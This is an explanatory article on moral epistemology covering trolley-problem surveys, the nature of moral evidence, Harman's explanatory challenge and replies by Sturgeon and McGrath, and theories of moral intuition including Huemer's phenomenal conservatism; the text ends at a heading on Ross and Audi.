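# Evidence for Moral Claims and the Reliability of Moral Judgment

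## Moral judgments, evidence and processes: the basic terms

Moral epistemology is the study of whether and how anyone can know, or at least have good reason to believe, that an act is wrong, a law unjust or a person good. Most people make moral judgments every day and defend them by appealing to a feeling that something is off, a general rule, a personal experience, an argument or the word of someone they trust. Philosophers dispute which of these are evidence, and for what. They also dispute which sources of moral judgment are reliable. These sources include people, professions and, lately, language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it). It is hard to see how anyone could check which of them tend to be right without an agreed list of right answers.

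### Switch and Footbridge

Two imaginary cases illustrate both disputes. In *Switch*, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track in time. A bystander can throw a switch to send the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In *Footbridge*, there is no side track, and the bystander is standing next to a very large man on a bridge over the track. If the bystander pushes the man off, his body will stop the trolley, which will kill him but save the five. The bystander's own body is too light to stop the trolley. The outcomes are fixed in both cases, so nobody may answer that the trolley might stop by itself.

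Philippa Foot devised the original trolley problem in 1967, with the driver making the choice. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave the choice to a bystander and compared it with the choice on the footbridge. Everybody she had asked agreed that the driver may turn the trolley and rejected the push from the footbridge. For the bystander, she relied on her own view that he may turn the trolley too.

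Researchers have since surveyed people's judgments on a larger scale. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) put versions of both cases to visitors to a research website. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* give philosophers' answers from 2020. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) used responses from some 70,000 visitors to a popular website about moral dilemmas.

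| Survey | Question | In favour of switching | In favour of pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hauser and colleagues | Is the act morally permissible? | 89% | 11% |
| PhilPeople | What ought one do? | 63% | 22% |
| Awad and colleagues | What should the man do? | 81% | 51% |

The usual summary, that most people approve of switching and reject pushing, fits Hauser's website visitors very well and the philosophers fairly well, but not the sample of Awad and colleagues, where a bare majority would push (their figures are averages across countries). Their participants were self-selected. Among the roughly 20,000 who filled in a questionnaire about themselves, three-quarters were men and three-quarters were under 32, and Awad and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 45 to 60% of people born after 1990 accepted the sacrifice in cases like Footbridge. Still, in all 42 countries more people would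 switch than would push. The gap between the cases therefore looks robust, but whether most people reject pushing depends on who is sampled.

The three questions in the table also differ. Calling an act permissible is a weaker claim than saying that one ought to do it. Thomson noticed that some people think morality requires the driver to turn the trolley, while others think only that he may. Someone in the second group can answer yes to Hauser's question but has no obvious answer to PhilPeople's, which may partly explain why a quarter of the philosophers gave some other answer about Switch.

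In both cases, acting kills one person and saves five. Anyone who approves of switching but condemns pushing needs a morally relevant difference between them. We can ask two separate questions about such a pair of verdicts. The question of evidence is what counts for or against the claim that switching is permissible, or that pushing is wrong. The question of trust is whether the process that produced these verdicts is the sort that gets moral matters right.

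Thomson addressed the question of evidence. She argued that the bystander in Switch redirects an existing threat from five people to one, by means that infringe nobody's rights, since turning a trolley onto another track does not in itself wrong anyone. The bystander who pushes a man off a bridge also redirects the threat from five to one, but the push infringes a right of the man's, and would do so even if he landed unhurt. If she is right, there is support for both verdicts, that the first bystander's act is permissible and that the second's is not, and this support doesn't depend on the psychology of the people who share them.

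After collecting the verdicts, Hauser and colleagues asked people to justify them, and most could not give a justification that accounted for their own answers. This seems to count against trusting the verdicts, though how much is unclear. In an example from the philosopher David Copp, recounted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology*, ordinary people reliably recognise dollar bills but have little idea of the economic and political conditions that make a piece of paper a dollar bill. Someone might likewise be good at recognising wrongdoing but have a poor grasp of what makes things wrong. The reverse is also possible, since a person may have an excellent argument for a verdict that he in fact reached by tossing a coin.

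### Claims, judgments, processes and evidence

A *moral claim* is a statement that something is right, wrong, good, bad, just, owed or permitted. "Pushing the man is wrong" is a moral claim, but "Most of Hauser's respondents think that pushing is wrong" is a claim about opinion, which would be true even if they were all mistaken.

A *moral judgment* is the state of accepting a moral claim, or a system's output that asserts one. The definition includes outputs so that it covers committees and machines. If a language model answers a question with "pushing the man is wrong", that output is a moral judgment, whether or not the model believes anything.

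A *judgment process* takes a question or case as input and produces a moral judgment. Examples include a gut reaction, an evening's deliberation, a hospital ethics committee and a language model. One person can use several processes, and they may produce different judgments. Thomson arrived at her view of Footbridge by comparing it with a series of variants, while a website visitor may have clicked on an answer within seconds of reading the case. A reason to distrust the visitor's quick response isn't automatically a reason to distrust Thomson's comparison, so anyone arguing that "moral judgment" is unreliable needs to specify which process they mean.

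*Evidence* for a claim is anything that makes the claim more likely to be true. It can be weak, and stronger evidence can outweigh it. A wet pavement is evidence of rain, even though a street-cleaning lorry may have wet it.

Much of the evidence that bears on moral claims is of this everyday kind, because most moral claims depend partly on facts. Thomson imagines that the five people on the track turn out to be mafiosi dressed as workmen, who tied the one workman to the side track hoping that somebody would turn the trolley onto him. Learning this would change many people's verdict on Switch without changing any of their moral principles.

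We can therefore distinguish *derived* moral claims, which follow from a moral principle together with facts, from *fundamental* ones, which don't rest on a further principle in this way. Take, for example, the principle of double effect, which Hauser and colleagues set out to test. It says that harming one person for a greater good may be permissible if the harm is a foreseen side effect, but not if it is the necessary means to that good. In Switch, the rescue would go just as well if the side track were empty, so the death is a side effect. In Footbridge, the rescue is impossible without the man's body, so his death (or at least the trolley's hitting him) is the means. Together, the principle and these facts imply that the rescue may be permissible in Switch but is not in Footbridge.

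An engineer could check the factual half of this. The principle is different, because facts about trolleys and bodies alone don't seem to yield a moral verdict. This is the gap between "is" and "ought". Philosophers often test a principle against further cases. In Thomson's best-known test, the side track loops back towards the five, and only the body of the person standing on it keeps the trolley from reaching them, so that person is now a means to the rescue. She judged that the bystander may still turn the trolley, because an extra stretch of track can hardly make a major moral difference. She was arguing against the idea that the wrong lies in using a person, but her case seems to raise the same problem for double effect in the simple form given above.

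Ordinary respondents are divided on this point. When Hauser and colleagues compared two cases that both involved throwing a switch, 72% said acting was permissible when the harm to the one person was a side effect, and 56% when it was the means. The difference affects people's judgments, but a majority still accept the harm as a means. A verdict like Thomson's, or a percentage like these, is evidence about the principle only if people would be less likely to have that reaction if the principle were true.

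A fundamental moral principle explains other moral claims, but it need not be more certain than they are. A principle about rights or about means may explain why pushing is wrong, yet many people are surer that pushing is wrong than they are of any such principle. Thomson treats it as a datum that shoving someone infringes one of his rights, and leaves it to the theorist of rights to explain why.

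### What "correct" could mean

The definition of evidence uses the word "true", and philosophers disagree about what it takes for a moral claim to be true or correct. In PhilPeople's survey of philosophers, 32% of respondents accepted or leaned towards naturalist realism, 27% non-naturalist realism, 21% constructivism, 11% expressivism and 5% error theory. Respondents could endorse more than one position.

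For a *moral realist*, a moral claim is correct when it matches a moral fact, and moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks about them. Evidence that pushing is wrong would be evidence of such a fact, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature. But temperature helps to cause the reading, and it is unclear whether moral facts help to cause moral beliefs. Schechter's *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics* discusses Gilbert Harman's challenge that moral facts play no part in the best explanation of why people hold their moral beliefs. Naturalists, who take moral facts to be natural facts open to empirical study, can answer that these facts are part of the explanation. Non-naturalists have to find some other connection between fact and belief.

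For a *constructivist*, a moral claim is correct when a suitable procedure of judgment would arrive at it. Contractarian theories offer one such procedure, since the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as appealing to what fully rational, unbiased and well-informed people would agree on. On a constructivist reading, there is no further fact that those people could be wrong about. Evidence about Footbridge is then evidence of what the procedure would yield. It would matter a good deal whether people keep their verdict once they know more and have nothing at stake. A raw survey percentage would be useful only as a hint of that.

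An *expressivist* holds that moral judgments express attitudes and do not describe anything. A. J. Ayer wrote in 1936 that someone who adds "you acted wrongly" to "you stole that money" states nothing further and merely shows disapproval. In later, subtler versions, Allan Gibbard takes moral judgment to be the acceptance of norms about what is forbidden, permitted or required, and Simon Blackburn tries to justify talking as though moral claims were true or false. For an expressivist, to call a judgment correct is roughly to endorse it. Facts about a case or a conflict with other attitudes can still give someone reason to revise an attitude, but "this is evidence that pushing is wrong" means something like "this is a reason to be more firmly against pushing".

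An *error theorist*, such as J. L. Mackie, agrees with the realist that moral claims purport to state facts but holds that there are no such facts. On this view, neither "pushing is wrong" nor "pushing is permissible" is true, and any apparent evidence for either is misleading. One can still gather evidence about what a particular moral code implies for Footbridge, or about whether a person's verdicts are consistent, but this evidence could not show that a verdict is correct.

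Realists, constructivists and expressivists all accept that moral judgments can be mistaken, so they can all ask whether a given process produces many mistakes. Error theorists hold that moral judgments are systematically false, so they can ask only whether the process is consistent or useful.

### Why a moral judge has no track record

When a weather forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, anyone can see the next day whether it rains. After several hundred such forecasts, an observer can count how often it rained and compare the forecaster with a rival. The test works because checking for rain takes no skill at forecasting. Similarly, a customer with no skill at spotting counterfeits can check Copp's dollar bills by asking a bank.

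Now suppose that one judge calls pushing wrong, another calls it permissible, and the bystander pushes. The trolley stops, five people survive and one dies. Both judges expected this because the outcome was part of the case description, so it doesn't favour either of them. The bystander may later regret pushing, or a court may convict him, but these are further facts about what people feel and decide, and it takes a moral judgment to say how they bear on whether he acted wrongly.

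*Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority* says that people assume they can independently check what most experts say against evidence, and grow sceptical when this does not seem to be true. The philosopher Sarah McGrath bases an argument about moral disagreement on the premise that ethics has no such check. According to the Prindle Institute's *What Should You Do in the Face of Moral Disagreement?*, she reasons that without an independent way to identify who is better at moral judgment, we ought to treat everyone else as our equal in it.

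The premise needs some qualification. A judge who condemns the push because the man is too light to stop the trolley has made a checkable mistake, and a judge who keeps making such mistakes deserves less trust on derived claims. One could also check how people fare after taking a judge's advice, but deciding which changes in their lives are for the better is itself partly a moral judgment. Neither check tests the fundamental claims. A judge's truth ratio, the share of their verdicts that are correct, is therefore very hard to measure.

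The lack of an outcome to check moral judgments against doesn't settle whether any of them are true. A realist will say that it limits what people can find out but doesn't change the moral facts, just as a murder that leaves no trace still has a culprit. An error theorist will say that it is what we would expect if there were no moral facts.

When there is no outcome to check moral judgments against, a test could use cases on which people agree, but it would identify only very bad judges. Nearly everyone thinks it wrong to torture an innocent child for fun, so good and mediocre judges would both pass, and a perfect score would be little evidence of how well either understands Footbridge. The answer key would also consist entirely of moral judgments, produced by processes whose trustworthiness the test was partly meant to establish. Harder cases don't have a stable majority on which to base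 a key. A judge who condemns the push agrees with the great majority of Hauser's respondents but with just under half of Awad's.

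## What makes something evidence for a moral claim

There can be evidence for moral verdicts even though nobody can check them against a list of known results. Evidence can be defined exactly in terms of probabilities.

### Raising a claim's probability

Suppose that someone hears of Footbridge for the first time and gives the claim that pushing is wrong a probability of 0.5. She then pictures the scene, and pushing strikes her as wrong. This reaction is a moral intuition, one of several things that might be evidence. How far it should move her depends on how likely she would be to have it if pushing were wrong, and how likely if pushing were permissible. Say that these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then gives the claim a new probability of

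(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 0.67.

The intuition raises the probability of the claim from 0.5 to 0.67, so it is evidence for the claim. If instead she recoils from all physical violence, justified or not, and would have the intuition with probability 0.8 whether or not the claim is true, the calculation becomes 0.40 / 0.80 and the probability stays at 0.5. Her intuition is then not evidence for the claim, however vivid it is.

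The two likelihoods matter only through their ratio, so 0.08 and 0.04 would have had the same effect as 0.8 and 0.4. The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who began at 0.1 would end at about 0.18, so two people can agree on how strong an intuition is as evidence and still disagree about pushing.

These figures are invented, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure the real ones. Many philosophers think that a fundamental moral truth could not have been false. If they are right, there is no possible situation in which the claim is false and we could observe how people react. The numbers therefore have to represent how confident someone should be, given what she knows. Mathematicians reason this way about Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The conjecture is either necessarily true or necessarily false, yet many mathematicians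 are more confident of it because no one has found a counterexample after a long search.

### Evidence, wrong-making features and causes of belief

In *Ethics and observation*, the first chapter of *The Nature of Morality* (1977), the philosopher Gilbert Harman imagines someone who rounds a corner, sees a group of youths pour gasoline on a cat and set it on fire, and sees at once that this is wrong. Three things in this case are easy to confuse.

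Evidence that an act is wrong is whatever raises the probability that it is wrong. Raising that probability is different from making the act wrong, as the cat's pointless agony does, and from causing someone to believe it is wrong, as the witness's upbringing helped to do by teaching her to care about animals. In *The Metaphysics of Moral Explanations*, Fogal and Risberg similarly separate two aims of moral inquiry, specifying which actions are wrong and explaining why they are wrong.

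Suppose a friend with good judgment calls to say that what happened round the corner was wrong. Her call is evidence, but it doesn't make the act wrong, since the act was already wrong before she called. The cat's pain would make the act wrong even if nobody ever found out about it, though it would then not be evidence for anyone. One item can also play several roles. When the witness hears the cat scream, she learns that it is in pain, which both raises the probability that the act is wrong and causes her to believe that it is.

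Some causes of a moral judgment have no bearing on whether it is true. If the witness condemns everything she sees on days when she has a headache, the headache produces her verdict but gives nobody a reason to accept it. Learning about the headache brings the two likelihoods closer together, which makes her verdict weaker evidence. Similarly, the objection "You only think that because of how your parents raised you" appeals to a cause, but it weakens the belief only if such an upbringing would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.

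### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume pointed out the gap between "is" and "ought" in 1740. Suppose that boiling a lobster alive causes it pain. To conclude that boiling lobsters alive is wrong, we could add two moral claims: that it is wrong to cause an animal pain without a good reason, and that the cook's convenience is not a good reason.

Logicians have found valid inferences that seem to go from nonmoral premises to moral conclusions. Sinhababu, in *The reliable route from nonmoral evidence to moral conclusions*, credits examples to Arthur Prior and Toomas Karmo. A simple inference in this style is "Lobsters feel pain, therefore either lobsters feel pain or boiling them is wrong." The conclusion follows and mentions wrongness, but the only reason to accept it is that lobsters feel pain, so it doesn't help us decide whether boiling them is wrong. Sinhababu cites Michael Huemer for the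 point that such inferences provide no substantive moral knowledge.

Non-moral facts can nevertheless be evidence for a moral claim when a principle links them. Suppose that a diner is 90% confident of the two moral claims about pain taken together and 30% confident that lobsters feel pain. If we treat these as independent and ignore any other reasons against boiling lobsters, she should be 27% confident that boiling them is wrong (0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27). If an experiment on lobster nerves then raises her confidence that they feel pain to 70%, her confidence in the moral claim should rise to 63%, even though the experimenters made no moral claims. A diner who gave the linking principle no credence would have no reason to change her confidence in the moral claim.

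Harman accepts this much. Given the principle that causing unnecessary suffering is wrong, he writes, seeing the cat on fire is observational evidence of wrongdoing. What he doubts is whether any observation supports the principle itself. (Sinhababu believes that induction can cross Hume's gap without starting from a moral principle, by way of facts about how often a belief-forming process yields truths, but one would first have to measure that.)

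### Harman's argument

Harman begins with the principle that we should always choose five people alive and one dead over one alive and five dead. Suppose a doctor in an emergency room can save either one badly injured patient or five others. Saving the five seems right, which confirms the principle. Now suppose the doctor has five patients who each need a different organ to survive, and a healthy man who is in hospital for routine tests has tissue that matches all of them. The principle implies that the doctor should cut him up for his organs. Surely the doctor must not do this, so the principle fails.

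A moral thought experiment tests a principle against our feelings about an imagined case. Physicists use thought experiments too, but they can also test a hypothesis in the world. Harman asks whether anyone can test a moral principle in the world as well.

Gilbert Harman accepts that people make moral observations. All observation depends on background theory, since nobody could see youths setting fire to a cat without knowing much about cats, gasoline and burning. If an observation is any opinion that results directly from perception, then "that's wrong" is as much an observation as "that's a cat". He thinks ethics differs from science in what explains the observation.

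A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." It is reasonable to explain his thought by supposing that a proton caused the trail he saw. If his training and expectations explained the thought equally well without a proton, the thought would not be evidence for one. A woman who sees youths burn a cat with gasoline thinks that the act is wrong. To explain her thought, we may need to assume that the youths, the gasoline and the cat are real, and that she has a certain moral sensibility. Assuming that the act really is wrong seems to add nothing to the explanation.

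Pust (2001), in *Against Explanationist Skepticism Regarding Philosophical Intuitions*, reconstructs the argument along these lines:

1. *The explanatory requirement.* Apart from claims about which judgments she makes, a person is justified in believing only what belongs to the best explanation of her making those judgments.
2. *The idleness of moral facts.* Moral claims do not belong to the best explanation of anyone's making the judgments that she makes.
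3. *Conclusion.* Nobody is justified in believing any moral claim.

Someone might object that the wrongness of burning the cat is itself evidence that causing needless suffering is wrong, because the principle explains why this act is wrong. Harman replies that "observation" can mean either what the witness observes, that the act is wrong, or the event of her thinking so. A moral principle may explain what she observes, but it doesn't seem to explain the event, and in physics a theory gets its support from the event. He also considers youths who burn the cat precisely because it is wrong, which might seem to give wrongness a causal role. He says their belief that it is wrong explains their behaviour, and they could have had that belief even if it were false.

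### Sturgeon's reply

In his essay "Moral Explanations", Nicholas Sturgeon disputes the claim that moral facts explain nothing. He points out that people routinely cite moral facts as explanations, as when they say that Hitler did what he did because he was morally depraved. Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022), a set of lecture notes, recounts his example of Midshipman Woodworth, who was supposed to lead the rescue of the Donner Party, a group trapped in the Sierra Nevada. Sturgeon explains Woodworth's conduct by saying that he was "no damned good". Sturgeon also considers why vigorous opposition to slavery, an old institution found throughout the New World, arose only in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and mainly in Britain, France and French- and English-speaking North America. His explanation is partly that slavery in North America was much worse than the earlier Latin American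 forms.

He uses a counterfactual test to decide whether such explanations are genuine. If an assumption is irrelevant to explaining some fact, the fact would still have been true had the assumption been false. So we should ask whether the witness would still have judged the youths' act wrong if it had not been wrong.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) describes two ways Sturgeon reads this question. He thinks it most natural to imagine the youths doing something else, such as petting the cat, since an act can't stop being wrong unless something non-moral about it also changes. The witness would then probably not have condemned them, so the wrongness passes the test. (It would fail for a witness who hates young people and condemns whatever they do, which is why Sturgeon regards the matter as usually an empirical one.) We could instead keep the burning and imagine that it was somehow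 not wrong. Sturgeon grants that the witness might well have condemned it anyway. But a physicist with a wildly mistaken background theory would likewise have "seen" a proton where there was none. On this reading, physical facts fail the test along with moral ones, so ethics has no special problem.

The calculation about Footbridge helps show how far this reply succeeds. If the youths are petting the cat, and so doing nothing wrong, the witness is very unlikely to condemn them, so her judgment is good evidence against that possibility. If they are burning the cat but burning cats for fun is permissible, she is about as likely to condemn them as she would be if it were wrong, unless the permissibility of cruelty would somehow have affected her moral sensibility. Her judgment is therefore good evidence that something cruel happened and, if cruelty is wrong, that something wrong happened. It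 is much less clear that her judgment is evidence for the principle that cruelty is wrong, which is what Harman was asking about.

The comparison with the mistaken physicist does not quite close this gap. A false theory of protons will normally lead to a false prediction that physicists can test, such as what they will see in another chamber or a stronger magnetic field. But when we suppose that cruelty is permissible and hold every non-moral fact fixed, we have stipulated that nobody will ever see anything different.

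Harman's side can also answer that passing the test isn't enough. If the kettle had not whistled, the water would not have been boiling and the tea would have been weak, but the whistle did not affect the tea. MIT OpenCourseWare lists a similar worry among those behind Harman's argument: wherever a moral explanation looks plausible, the natural facts that accompany the moral one seem to explain the same thing, which would leave the moral fact with no effects of its own. Woodworth was vain, indecisive, unreliable and indifferent to the people he was meant to save. Once we know this, adding that he was no damned good does not seem to explain anything further. Schechter similarly objects that Hitler's racism, paranoia and megalomania explain his actions without any mention of depravity. Sturgeon's examples would answer Harman only if moral facts were indispensable to the explanation, a demand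 that Schechter credits to Geoffrey Sayre-McCord.

Sturgeon's best answer is that the moral facts and the natural facts are the same facts. According to Pomona College's notes, he thinks that being no damned good consists in being vain, indecisive and so on, much as being water consists in being H2O. Chemists discovered that water is H2O rather than making it true by definition, and they could in principle turn out to be wrong. If moral facts are natural facts in this way, they explain whatever those natural facts explain. But Sturgeon still has to say how people discover that a given trait makes someone bad, which is not easy, according to the notes. Non-naturalists also can't give this answer, because they deny that moral facts are natural facts. Majors (2007), in *Moral explanation*, surveys the limitations of the counterfactual test but still argues that moral properties are indispensable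 to explanation, and that even non-naturalists should stay open to the possibility that these properties have causal effects.

### Mathematics and the explanatory requirement

One can also resist Harman by denying that we have evidence for a fact only if it helps explain our observations. He calls this assumption "too strong" as it stands. Facts about the average American citizen never explain why we observe anything about a particular American. We can still have evidence for them, because we can define them in terms of facts about particular citizens. So there could be evidence for moral facts if they reduced to natural facts that do explain observations. Harman objects that nobody has given a precise reduction. Nobody has a precise reduction for colours either, but we find it useful to say that something looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue. He sees no similar use for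 saying that someone judges an act wrong because it is wrong.

Mathematics is a harder test for the requirement. Nobody can perceive the number 12 or be in causal contact with it, yet 5 + 7 = 12 is as secure as anything we know. Harman answers that scientists rely on mathematics to explain their observations, so the success of those explanations is indirect evidence for mathematics. He thinks ethics, unlike mathematics, fails the requirement, because scientists never seem to need a purely moral assumption in the same way.

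This gives mathematics some evidence, but it seems to leave out the evidence mathematicians use. Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime convinces people who know no physics. If usefulness in explaining observations were the only support, a theorem would have none until a scientist found a use for it. Harman could reply that this usefulness supports mathematics as a whole, including the parts with no applications. That is plausible for arithmetic but less so for branches that no scientist has ever used. It also implies that a child's grounds for believing that 5 + 7 = 12 depend on sciences she has never heard of.

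If mathematicians do have some other kind of evidence, moral philosophers may hope to have it too, but the two subjects differ in an important way. In *Moral Knowledge* (2019), Sarah McGrath notes that "Slavery is unjust" now looks about as obvious as 1 + 1 = 2. But countless people in the past understood the claim about slavery and thought it obviously false, whereas hardly anyone who understood 1 + 1 = 2 has ever thought it false. Phillips (2020), in a review also titled *Moral Knowledge*, replies that McGrath picked the wrong kind of moral claim. Claims such as "If an action causes pain, that is a reason not to do it" are better candidates for being self-evident. A slaveholder could have accepted this one and insisted that other reasons outweighed the pain. Phillips still concedes that the moral cases are less clear than the mathematical ones.

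Predictions are also a problem for the requirement. In an example from Schechter, someone sees a pot of water on a hot stove and comes to know that it will boil. The future boiling does not explain her present belief. But the heat of the stove explains both what she sees and the later boiling, so we could relax the requirement to admit whatever follows from the best explanation of what she sees. It is not obvious that the relaxed requirement would admit any moral principles.

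Pust objects more generally that the requirement defeats itself. It is a claim about what people are justified in believing. If moral claims play no part in explaining why people make their judgments, claims about justification don't seem to play one either, in which case nobody is justified in believing the requirement. A defender could try to reduce facts about justification to natural facts, such as facts about which methods tend to produce true beliefs. But Harman left the same strategy open for ethics, so the defender would need to explain why it works for justification and not for ethics.

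Schechter suggests a more modest version, on which people may start with moral beliefs that are justified on some other basis, such as intuition, but lose that justification if they get good reason to think that moral facts are neither part of their evidence nor part of what best explains it. David Enoch, who defends non-natural moral facts, would reject even this version. He argues that someone deciding what to do has to assume that there is an answer to the question of what she should do, and that a belief can be justified by being indispensable to deliberation, just as it can by being indispensable to explanation. His argument concerns normative facts in general, so it needs a further step to support moral facts in particular.

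### McGrath's hypothesis

McGrath (2021), in *Moral Confirmation vs. Moral Explanation*, rejects Harman's assumption that a claim gets support only from what it explains. The probabilistic definition supports her view, since one thing can make another more likely without either explaining the other. For example, a falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm, but low air pressure explains both. She concludes that observation can confirm moral claims as it confirms scientific ones, even if moral facts are necessary, have no effects and can be known without observation. She still thinks that moral explanations differ from certain kinds of non-moral explanation, but she considers this a point about metaphysics.

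Her book has a broader working hypothesis, that people can acquire moral knowledge in any of the ways they acquire ordinary empirical knowledge, and a companion hypothesis, that the same things can prevent both. Testimony is one such way. Observation is another, and the hypothesis looks most vulnerable there. Her main example can be filled in as follows. Suppose you think it is seriously wrong to lie to dying patients about how long they have left, and then learn that a nurse you regard as thoroughly decent does so regularly. You might think less of the nurse, or you might become less sure that the lies are wrong, and in some versions of the case the second response is the reasonable one. Say you began 60% confident that the lies are seriously wrong, and you think a person like her would tell them regularly with probability 0.1 if they were and 0.5 if they were not. Your confidence should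 fall to 0.06 / 0.26, or about 23%.

McGrath calls confirmation *indirect* when evidence supports a moral claim by supporting a non-moral claim that grounds it, as the experiment on lobster nerves does. McGrath counts the nurse's behaviour as *direct* confirmation, because the nurse's telling the lies is not what would make them permissible.

Phillips finds the argument persuasive but the label potentially misleading. The nurse's habits bear on the question only if you assume she is a decent person who would not regularly do serious wrong. That assumption is itself moral, and you presumably accepted it by judging her conduct with moral beliefs you already had. When physicists test a theory, they also rely on assumptions, for example about how cloud chambers work, so relying on one doesn't set ethics apart. But the case shows only that observation can revise moral beliefs when combined with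 other moral beliefs that already have some support.

Phillips also suggests a reply for those who think that core moral truths can be known only through armchair reflection. Borrowing from T. M. Scanlon, they could distinguish mixed moral claims, which depend partly on natural facts, from pure ones, which neither make nor presuppose claims about such facts. What you learn about the nurse may change how confident you should be in a pure claim, but it can't change whether the claim is true. Although this reply defends the independence of morality from natural facts, it concedes to McGrath that observation can be evidence about pure moral claims.

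Kornblith, in *Where Does Moral Knowledge Come From?*, objects that cases like the nurse's involve people who can already think morally. McGrath says that her arguments tend to favour an "economical" account of moral knowledge, on which it comes from the same general capacities as the rest of what we know. An "extravagant" account adds a special capacity for morality, as Noam Chomsky's theory does for language. Kornblith imagines someone who serves roughly equal slices of pie to everyone else and a far larger one to himself. The other diners believe at once that this is unfair. They might have learned to see this through general powers of observation and reasoning, or they might have been born with something like a fairness detector, fallible but fairly reliable in normal surroundings. Kornblith thinks that McGrath's examples leave both options open and that we need psychologists' work on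 the origins of moral belief to choose between them. McGrath's hypothesis could still be true if such a detector were discovered, since it allows moral knowledge to have other sources, but observation would then not fully explain how the diners got their first beliefs about fairness.

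## Intuitions about cases and principles

The huge slice of pie in Kornblith's example strikes the diners as unfair without their having to work it out. Philosophers call such a reaction an intuition, and much of moral philosophy consists of collecting intuitions about imagined cases and looking for principles that fit them. In Harman's example, a surgeon could save five patients by cutting up a healthy man, and most people react by thinking he must not do it. Philosophers treat this reaction as a serious problem for any theory that implies he should. Whether they are right to do so depends on what an intuition is and why having one is a reason to believe anything.

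### What an intuition is

Someone has a *moral intuition* when a moral claim seems true to her and she has not inferred it from her other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) compares this definition with two rivals.

On the simpler rival account, an intuition is a belief that the person hasn't consciously inferred from other beliefs. This avoids adding a new kind of mental state, but people can have intuitions that they don't believe. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of two lines looks longer even to someone who has measured both and knows they are equal. Similarly, as Bedke points out in *Intuitionism in Ethics*, many act consequentialists, who think the right act is always the one with the best outcome, plausibly still have the intuition that the surgeon would be acting wrongly, even though they don't believe it. The belief account also counts too many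 beliefs as intuitions. A hungry person believes that she is hungry without inferring it from anything, but nobody would call that belief an intuition.

The other rival view is that an intuition is an inclination to believe something. This accounts for the consequentialist, who still feels drawn to condemn the surgeon, but people have far more inclinations than intuitions. In *Thinking about Cases*, Shelly Kagan (2001) says that he is immediately disposed to believe that Washington is the capital of the United States but has no intuition that it is. Ernest Sosa's narrower version counts only inclinations that come merely from understanding the claim. That excludes the belief about Washington, but someone driving home in heavy traffic may be inclined in this way to accept hundreds of claims without having any intuitions.

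On the third account, an intuition is a distinct conscious state in which a claim seems true. George Bealer's example is De Morgan's law that if A and B are not both true, at least one of them is false. When people first consider it, it often seems neither true nor false, but after a moment's reflection it just seems true. Timothy Williamson replies that when he looks for such a state in himself, he finds only a conscious inclination to believe. It is hard to see how to settle a disagreement about introspection, but the seeming account fits both the conflicted consequentialist and the driver.

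The choice among the three accounts of intuition matters for evidence mainly because it affects whether a consequentialist can get rid of counterevidence by changing his mind. If intuitions are beliefs, he gets rid of it when he talks himself out of condemning the surgeon. On the other two accounts, his reaction persists and may still count against his theory.

A guess differs from an intuition because someone can guess that a coin will land heads without its seeming true that it will. Habits are harder to distinguish from intuitions. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick observes in *Methods of Ethics* that people often see what is polite at a glance, as clearly as what is right, and need some reflection to discover that custom is the final authority on politeness. He suspects that everyone's moral code contains some rules that rest on custom in this way. One could test a rule by asking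 whether it would still seem binding if the custom were different. A rule against torture seems to pass this test, though a rule about which fork to use fails it.

Psychologists often use the word "intuition" more broadly. Musschenga (2010), in *The epistemic value of intuitive moral judgements*, quotes Jonathan Haidt's definition of a moral intuition as a moral judgment that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of liking or disliking, and without awareness of any reasoning steps. A verdict produced by a flash of disgust would count as an intuition for Haidt but might not for Bealer, so an experiment on quick reactions isn't necessarily an experiment on what philosophers call intuitions.

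### Huemer's principle

Michael Huemer defends *phenomenal conservatism*. According to this principle, if something seems true to you and you believe it for that reason, your belief has some justification unless you have grounds for doubting it. The principle covers sight and memory as well as intuition. Applied to ethics, it gives a short argument:

1. If a claim seems true to someone, she has some justification for believing it, unless she has grounds for doubt.
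2. Some moral claims seem true to people, such as that enjoyment is better than excruciating pain.
3. People lack sufficient grounds for doubting at least some of these claims.
4. So some moral beliefs are justified.

Huemer defends the first premise by arguing that rejecting it is self-defeating. Nearly everything we believe rests in the end on how things seem. A chemist believes that the needle on her dial points to 40 because it looks that way, and a logician accepts a rule of inference because it seems valid. If seeming true gave a claim no support, neither of them would be justified. Nor would a critic of phenomenal conservatism, who rejects it because his objections seem sound.

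This argument shows that some seemings must justify beliefs if anything does, but it doesn't show that all of them do. A critic could hold that a seeming justifies a belief only if it comes from a process that usually yields truths, a requirement that Bedke associates with Peter Markie. This critic can still trust her eyes and her logic while leaving open whether moral intuitions qualify. Defenders of Huemer can answer with the case of someone whom a demon deceives by giving her experiences exactly like ours. Her belief-forming processes are unreliable, yet she seems as justified as we are in believing that there is a table in front of her.

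A moral example makes Huemer's principle look less plausible. To a man raised in a segregated town, marriage between people of different races may simply seem wrong. The principle implies that he has some justification for thinking so until he acquires grounds for doubt. A defender can add that he could easily acquire such grounds, just by learning how the town taught him to react. A critic will say that he never had any justification.

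In the Footbridge calculation, phenomenal conservatism roughly allows someone to assume, without measuring this first, that pushing is more likely to seem wrong to her if it is wrong than if it isn't. It doesn't specify how much more likely. Huemer (2005) does say in *Ethical Intuitionism* that justification comes in degrees, and that the more obvious something seems, the stronger its initial justification.

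### Self-evidence in Ross and Audi

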